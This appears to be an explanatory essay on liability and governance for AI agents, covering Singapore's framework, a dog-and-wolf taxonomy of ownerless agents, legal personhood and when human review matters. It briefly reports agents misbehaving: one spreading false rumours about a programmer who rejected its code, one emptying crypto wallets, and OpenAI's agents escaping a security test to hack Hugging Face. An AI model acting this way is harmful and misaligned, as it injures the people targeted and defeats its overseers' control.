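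Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the country's media and technology regulator published in January 2026, offers voluntary general guidance. It recommends that organisations first assess an agent's risks and limit what it can access. They should then name the people responsible for it, decide which actions need human approval, test and monitor the agent, and give its users the information and training they need. The framework also recommends checking whether human oversight works, because automation bias can weaken it.

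One of the framework's more useful ideas is that each agent should have its own identity, which may link it to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. If an agent deletes a file, the organisation can then use the log to trace the deletion to someone. But the framework assumes that an organisation has chosen to run the agent and wants to control it.

Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, also consider agents without an owner. Their proposal borrows from medieval English law on dogs and wild animals, and sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organisation controls them and can answer for them. The examples come from Farrar's report and from an interview with Weinstock in the Harvard Gazette, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

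| | Someone answers for it | Nobody clearly answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | **Pomeranian**: Air Canada's chatbot | **Fox**: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| High risk | **Pit bull**: a self-driving car, or a system that ranks emergency patients | **Wolf**: an agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets and has no identifiable owner |

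The owner of a low-risk AI agent pays for its mistakes, and a more dangerous agent needs closer regulation as well. For agents without an owner, Weinstock wants incentives to bring them under control. A bank's website could refuse any agent that doesn't carry a tag identifying its owner, and a shop could let unknown agents browse but not buy. This is practical because the bank doesn't need to find an agent's owner to keep the agent out.

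The proposal's weakness is that it treats control and responsibility as the same thing. Farrar gives an example of agents escaping control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a security test and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI hadn't expected this, but everybody knew whose agents they were, so there was still a company to answer for them. An agent has no one to answer for it only if nobody can trace who started it, or if that person has disappeared or has no money. Poor logging may explain many of the cases where no owner can be found.

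Weinstock also mentions legal personhood for AI, perhaps like that of a company, so that people could sue an agent directly. Shruti Rajagopalan argues against relying on this in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years, the law has dealt with nonhuman legal persons, such as companies, through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no such officeholder. Winning a case against an agent would also be worth little to a victim unless the agent had money or insurance.

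### When nobody examined the decision

When a company is clearly liable for harm, victims know whom to sue and don't have to find out which employee did what. The company can also choose the cheapest way to prevent harm. If an automatic check stops more errors than a tired reviewer, a company that pays for every error will use the check.

The objection is that no person examined the individual decision. A patient refused treatment by software may later receive compensation, but no person considered their case before the refusal or can explain it from memory. Rajagopalan's point about officeholders also applies, since a court can't question an AI agent about its motives as it can question a doctor.

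Liability also works badly for small losses. Moffatt pursued Air Canada for 15 months over a few hundred dollars. Suppose a chatbot costs 1,000 customers $650 each, and 2% of them claim. The company pays $13,000 for $650,000 of harm, so it has little reason to spend $100,000 on a better chatbot. Regulators or class actions can narrow this gap, but assigning liability alone doesn't. Other harms are hard to express in money. Schneier notes that Google's AI summary falsely identified the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender. A payment years later wouldn't fully repair that harm.

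The strength of this objection depends partly on how useful the human review would have been. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim hasn't meaningfully reviewed it, so replacing that doctor with a legally liable company removes only a signature. A caseworker who phones the applicant and finds a mistake in the file provides a benefit that later compensation can't replace. When a decision could deprive someone of liberty or medical care, there is a strong case for requiring real review beforehand. For a wrong seat reservation, a refund and a way to complain are usually enough.

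Nobody checks every image in retinal screening or every turn a self-driving car makes, but someone examines the system before it goes into use, an insurer covers it, and a regulator can withdraw it. Most general-purpose agents have none of these safeguards. A company that deploys one may be fully liable for a task that nobody ever tested, and if the company is small and uninsured, the person it harmed may recover very little.
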